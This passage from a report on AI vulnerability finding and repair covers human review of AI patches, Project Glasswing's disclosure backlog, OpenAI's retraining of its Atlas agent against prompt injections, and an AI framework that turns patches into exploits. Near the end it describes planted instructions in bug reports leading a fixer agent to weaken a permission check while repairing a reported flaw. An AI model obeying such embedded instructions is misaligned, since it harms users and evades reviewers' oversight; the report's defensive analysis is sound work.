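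This argument is strongest for the complex vulnerabilities in their study, where most of the patches were wrong. Wheeler points out that many vulnerabilities need only a change to one line or a few adjacent lines, and reading such a patch should take less time than finding and writing it. If four out of five patches are correct, as with the best configurations above, reviewers will also spend much less of their time rejecting patches. But a reviewer who sees only the cases that fail verification will mostly get the hard ones, where an AI patch saves the least work.

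#### Automation bias and loss of practice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. It is probably a greater danger for people who review every repair than for those who review only the ones that fail verification. Someone who reads dozens of patches that have passed all the tests, and finds most of them correct, may start approving the rest after only a glance. A patch that has failed a check should make the reviewer more careful.

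Organisations can reduce automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. A reviewer who has to answer for a patch may therefore read it more carefully than one whose approval is a formality.

Reviewing only the exceptions also causes people to lose practice. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's skills decline. A reviewer who sees only the exceptions has to judge the hardest cases without having read the ordinary changes around them.

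Recent evidence makes this worry more credible. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues also cite, ran randomised experiments in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving a significant amount of time on average. The effect could be smaller for an engineer who already knows the code.

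#### Help from AI critics

An AI critic, a model that looks for faults in a proposed patch, can support reviewers. Google has built several. Chrome's critic agent compares candidate fixes, picks the best one and prepares material to help a developer evaluate it. Other agents write tests for the fix, which Google says can save up to weeks of developer time. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that Google built to help Linux maintainers catch bugs.

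The experiment by Bowman and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because people answered exam questions better with an unreliable assistant than without one. But judging a patch is very different from answering exam questions. *The Oversight Game* also cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues as evidence that weak models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but not when the gap in ability is too large.

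Google's account of its Chrome agents doesn't say how many wrong patches developers catch with the critic's help, or how many they would catch without it. The agents clearly save time, but their effect on accuracy is unknown. A critic may make the same errors as the fixer if the two models are alike, and its approval could make a human reviewer less careful.

### What companies send to people

The best-documented repair systems use automated checks to discard bad patches, then send the ones that pass to people to read. This is nearly the opposite of sending people only the cases that fail.

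Google DeepMind's CodeMender uses debuggers, fuzzing and other tools to find the cause of a flaw, then writes and tests a patch. It also uses a language model to compare the original and modified code for regressions. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, explained that only patches that passed this validation went to human researchers, who reviewed all of them before submission. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn didn't say how many patches the researchers had rejected, which would have helped measure how often the checks were wrong.

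In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The system writes patches for memory errors in C and C++ code. It checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests before Google engineers review it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, call this human review "a temporary measure during this beta phase". If Google stops reviewing the patches, only the project's maintainers will read them before they go into the code. Kilian and Ingram say that maintainers are overwhelmed with AI submissions, so the remaining review could be weaker.

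Google also offers CodeMender to business customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, say that developers review and approve every patch before it enters the codebase. Google Cloud's product page, *Protect codebases at machine speed*, has a promise that sounds more like a fully closed loop, to "Eliminate manual verification and patching". The two accounts are compatible if "manual verification" means proving that a flaw is real, which CodeMender does by running an exploit in a sandbox.

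Chrome's developers also review the fixes that its agents prepare. Mandiant's guide similarly recommends letting an agent only propose a change, then running the original proof of concept and the project's tests against it, and then having an engineer review it before merging. Czarniak would filter findings the same way, sending a person only those whose exploits work in the sandbox and discarding the rest. That saves time but can miss real flaws, because an exploit may fail only because the agent wrote it badly.

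In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) released the guide that Wheeler edited with contributors. In its announcement, OpenSSF tells developers to "Never trust AI patches blindly" and to require both automated tests and human peer review before merging. It also recommends confirming each finding in a separate step, because an agent that searches for flaws and validates them at the same time often dismisses real ones.

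In its documentation for Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, OpenAI advises users to fix a single finding first, judge the quality of the patch and its verification, and scale up once the workflow meets their standards. It still recommends keeping each fix small so that people can review it easily. However, one good patch is weak evidence that the workflow is reliable. If 20% of a fixer's accepted patches are wrong, the first will still be right 80% of the time, and the first five will all be right about a third of the time.

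None of these organisations describes merging security fixes that no person has read. The closest example of people reviewing only the exceptions comes from AI companies' general software development. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, sets out steps of AI adoption. At step 3, development is automated, other AI systems review the code, and people handle only the exceptions. At step 4, AI starts most of the work and hundreds or thousands of agents run at once. Cherny wrote that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4."

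The post doesn't show that Anthropic merges security repairs without review. Anthropic also says that a person approves the outputs when Claude "leads" a piece of research and development. But Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can approve something without understanding it.

### The cost of reviewing everything

Supporters of review by exception can reply that people who review every repair can also miss flawed ones. In the P2PATCH experiments, reviewers read every patch and approved some that left a known attack route open, but they also rejected others that had passed every automated check.

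Review also leaves a known flaw open for longer. Czarniak cites Mandiant's estimate that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch exists. In the worked example, 45 correct repairs would have to wait while someone looked for the 11 wrong ones. If attackers are already using a flaw, even an incomplete patch may be worth releasing immediately.

But the delay depends heavily on who reviews the fixes. Google says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days for Chrome, even though developers still review each fix. A volunteer maintainer with a full-time job may need weeks. The argument about delay is therefore stronger for small open-source projects than for the large companies most able to build a find-and-fix loop.

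Teams can also limit the damage from a bad patch after release. Czarniak recommends automated rollbacks, along with permanent records of which model proposed a fix, which tests it passed and who approved it. Rollbacks work well when a patch visibly breaks something, but they help much less when it leaves the flaw open, because nobody knows the patch needs rolling back.

### Sampling accepted repairs

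A company could check a random sample of accepted repairs instead of reviewing all or none of them. This is close to the random inspections in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the worked example, 11 of the 56 accepted patches were wrong, so a random sample of 10 would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would have shown the company that its checks were letting mistakes through, which it could not have learned by reviewing only failed cases.

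A small sample gives only a rough error rate. If 2 out of 10 patches sampled from a large pool are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. Finding a wrong patch also takes more checking as the loop improves. If only 1% of accepted patches are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding one. These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises a wrong patch. Even then, sampling would leave most of the wrong patches in the accepted pile.

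Bodkin and colleagues propose a sampling scheme for AI companies that tests people's understanding rather than the patches. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a code change or an experiment, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce their answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

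Auditors would pick some of the work at random and some because of warning signs, such as little evidence of human review. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Because auditors wouldn't select work based on failed tests, the audits could include repairs that a find-and-fix loop had accepted.

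An engineer can understand a patch well and still miss a flaw in it, so a passed audit wouldn't prove that the repair was correct. An audit would show even less about a retrained model. The proposal requires a thorough understanding of how a team designed and built its work, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry has that knowledge. The team behind the retrained email assistant could pass by explaining which attacks it used in training and what the tests showed, without knowing why the model now ignores the planted message.

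## What faster repair gains and what it exposes

Human checks take time, and people already know of far more flaws than they have repaired. The main evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, so they can repair important software before attackers get similar tools. Most of that software is ordinary software rather than AI systems, but a backlog can form in any loop that finds flaws faster than it repairs them.

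### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in software security used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, but is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

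Anthropic gives three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some patches come without a public notice, so Anthropic may have missed them. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws already patched.

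The backlog has grown since then. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes May totals for all severities of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, 97 of them patched. By 30 November the totals were 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

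The security company VulnCheck, a critic of the project, gives a much bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It reports 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, with 15 new fixes and nearly 12,000 new findings since September. These numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which is incomplete. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The dashboard count had risen by about 200 by the end of November, so the figure of 15 probably reflects poor record-keeping more than a halt in repairs. Most of the 37,966 findings were also still unchecked, and maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about.

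Complaints about the discrepancies are still fair. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to the lack of detail behind the May figures and found it strange that so few flaws had a patch. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and judged the criticism partly right. Cornelißen also pointed out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

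Checking the findings takes up much of the time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to do the checking. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

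Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to repair first. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A fixer that followed Claude's ratings would treat almost every flaw as a high priority.

Repair goes faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers repairing their own code, without having to rely on volunteers or go through a disclosure process. Anthropic says it has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An AI company that repairs its own assistant has the same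 advantage. These totals don't show how many of the repairs were correct.

### Reports that come with patches

Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, tries to relieve maintainers by giving them fixes as well as reports. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, to search for flaws, then check the findings and work on fixes with the maintainers.

The first week of Patch the Planet covered 19 projects and turned up hundreds of bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* lists 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which the projects had accepted, and 51 public bug reports, 19 of which had led to a fix. That left 27 changes and 32 reports open. The list omits flaws that the engineers reported privately and includes new tests and features, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities were fixed.

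The fastest repairs came from aiohttp, a Python library for web communication. Its maintainers received a private report of several flaws and merged eight fixes within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour period. They wrote the fixes themselves, so this case shows how fast people can work from a good report but isn't evidence of an automated fixer's speed.

Searching for vulnerabilities has become much faster. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a complete set-up for fuzzing a heavily reviewed C library, a task that Trail of Bits estimates would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. Trail of Bits concludes that the hard work now comes after discovery, in confirming a flaw, rating it correctly and writing a patch that maintainers will accept. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells this kind of expertise, but Anthropic, which sells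 a model that finds flaws, says much the same.

### Quick repairs to an AI product

The best-known example in an AI product is OpenAI's December 2025 repair of its Atlas browser agent with a retrained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI made the repair in response to a new class of prompt injections. Its automated attacker used strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports, and some attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

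OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop" and says it can also start from attacks seen in real use, which OpenAI would imitate and then train against. The account shows that a company can find and repair such a flaw before any known outside attack, but OpenAI doesn't state how long the December repair took from discovery to release.

OpenAI had an advantage over the maintainers of most software because it could give the retrained model to all Atlas users itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make people switch, so they can go on using the old version for years.

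### How attackers use patches

Installation matters because releasing a patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the change was meant to prevent. Systems without the patch are then in more danger than before. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update. But in open-source software the patch itself is public, so withholding the details only slows attackers down.

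AI has shortened that delay. On 16 November 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no person involved. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the framework, exploit_agent, which monitors popular web applications for patches, looks for the flaw each one fixes, and writes and runs an exploit. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider shift from simple prompting to multi-agent frameworks.

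Google's researchers found the framework on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims, so the operator was attacking real organisations. The server also held tools for other kinds of attack, and Riley doesn't say how many victims were compromised using exploits made from patches, or how long the framework took to make each exploit.

In another case from Google's report, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printing, in late August, before the company had a patch. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign, which probably also used language models, hit hundreds of organisations. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers now think operators of internet-facing systems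 realistically have about 24 hours to install a patch.

The race between attackers and users starts whenever a patch comes out, which is a reason to get the patch right the first time, not to hold it back indefinitely. If the first version leaves part of the flaw open, developers have to release a second, users have to update again, and attackers get another chance at everyone who is slow. Meanwhile, the incomplete patch shows attackers where to look. P2PATCH's repeated attacks showed that incomplete patches are common enough for this to matter.

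A retrained model reveals less to attackers than a code patch does. An outsider who talks to the email assistant through a company's servers has no old and new code to compare, and would have to experiment to learn what the model now resists. The repair's opacity, which makes it hard for reviewers to judge, also makes it hard for attackers to exploit.

EconoTimes reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will shorten its own deadline for disclosing high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days. One argument for this is that other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and attackers with similar models could find the same flaws. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on a patch, and if the patch isn't ready after 30 days, attackers will learn of a flaw that every user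 still has.

### Attacks on the loop itself

A find-and-fix loop also creates things worth stealing, such as the attacker model, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. Anthropic had similar worries about Mythos Preview. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and it limited access to selected users. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals in October, creating three levels of access.

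The store of findings is also a target for theft. A thief who copied Anthropic's records in May would have obtained 827 confirmed, serious flaws that the maintainers had not yet heard about. When discovery outpaces repair, the store grows, and so does the damage a single theft could do. Developers of AI systems also have to keep old attacks so they can rerun them on each new model. An attack that no longer works on the newest model may still work on an older one or on a competitor's product.

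The exploit_agent case shows how easily such material can leak. Its operator left the framework and the stolen data on a server that outsiders could reach. A company that made the same mistake with its test server could expose its automated attacker, its proofs of concept and descriptions of every known flaw it had not yet fixed.

Outsiders can also attack testing agents, as Pasquini and Bazyli found in a study of ten such agents. A testing agent has to read whatever the target contains, including web pages, messages and code comments, any of which may hold planted instructions. The agent may also have passwords for the system under test and permission to run attack tools, so an outsider would gain more by misleading it than by misleading an ordinary chatbot.

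A fixer can do even more damage because it is allowed to change the product. Suppose a stranger reports a real flaw in the email assistant and hides in the report an instruction to weaken a permission check elsewhere. A fixer that followed it could repair the reported flaw and add a new one in the same patch, and the replay test would pass. Under David C's rule on privileges, a fixer that reads strangers' reports could propose a change but should not be able to release one.

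Such attacks could become real. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes Google's May 2026 warning that AI software had become "a primary target for exploitation".

Even without an outside attack, automatic repair can break working systems, as many of Team Atlanta's wrong patches would have done. A person who installs a bad patch on one machine may notice the problem before installing it on others, but a loop that installs it everywhere at once spreads the problem before anyone can notice.

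### When a late repair is worse than a wrong one

Suppose a patch is ready and the choice is whether to release it now or review it first. Let *L* be the harm to expect from leaving the flaw open during the review, *W* the extra harm a wrong patch would do, and *q* the chance that the patch is wrong. If reviewers catch every wrong patch, and a wrong patch gives no protection at all, releasing now is better when

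(1 − *q*)*L* > *qW*

If 20% of patches are wrong, about the rate for the best configurations in Team Atlanta's test, releasing now is better unless a wrong patch would do more than four times as much harm as the delay. This calculation favours waiting because it assumes that reviewers catch every error and that a wrong patch stops no attacks. In practice, reviewers miss some errors, and an incomplete patch may still stop some attacks.

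Suppose that reviewing a patch for the email assistant takes three days, and that a wrong patch would cost the company $5,000 by blocking legitimate mail. If nobody is known to be using the flaw, the expected loss from leaving it open might be $100 a day, or $300 over the review. Waiting is then better, because an 80% chance that the patch prevents that loss is worth $240, while a 20% chance that the patch is wrong has an expected cost of $1,000. If attackers are already sending planted emails and the expected loss is $5,000 a day, the expected benefit of patching now rises to $12,000, and the company should release the patch immediately.

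Whether attackers are already using a flaw therefore matters most, and for most flaws there is no sign that they are. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks for only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. That count understates the danger, because some attacks go unnoticed and prompt patches may have prevented others. Attacks can also increase quickly. Faisal reports that the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them) averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, but reached 22 in August. A loop could reasonably release patches immediately for flaws under attack and send the rest through a slower review, as long as someone keeps watching for new attacks.

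Whether to deploy a patch quickly also depends on which harms people can undo. A company can't make a contract secret again once an outsider has read it, but it can remove a patch that blocks mail and restore service within minutes, which favours speed. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patch that corrupts stored data, because removing the patch doesn't restore the data. Removing a patch also brings back the original flaw, which attackers now know about if the patch was public.

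Both kinds of harm grow with the number of systems that depend on the software. If thousands of products use the same library, a late repair leaves them all open to attack, and a wrong one may break them all at once. Developers can release a patch to a small share of users first and watch for problems, but this leaves everyone else exposed a little longer. Like a rollback, it also helps little when a patch leaves the flaw open. For widely used open-source software, that may be a worse mistake than breaking something, because the patch points attackers to a flaw that thousands of products still have. If nobody is attacking such a library yet, careful review is worth a delay of a few days.

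A quicker measure often avoids much of the dilemma. While someone reviews the proper repair, the company could block the email assistant from sending files to outside addresses by any route. The restriction takes minutes to apply or remove, and it reveals little about the flaw.
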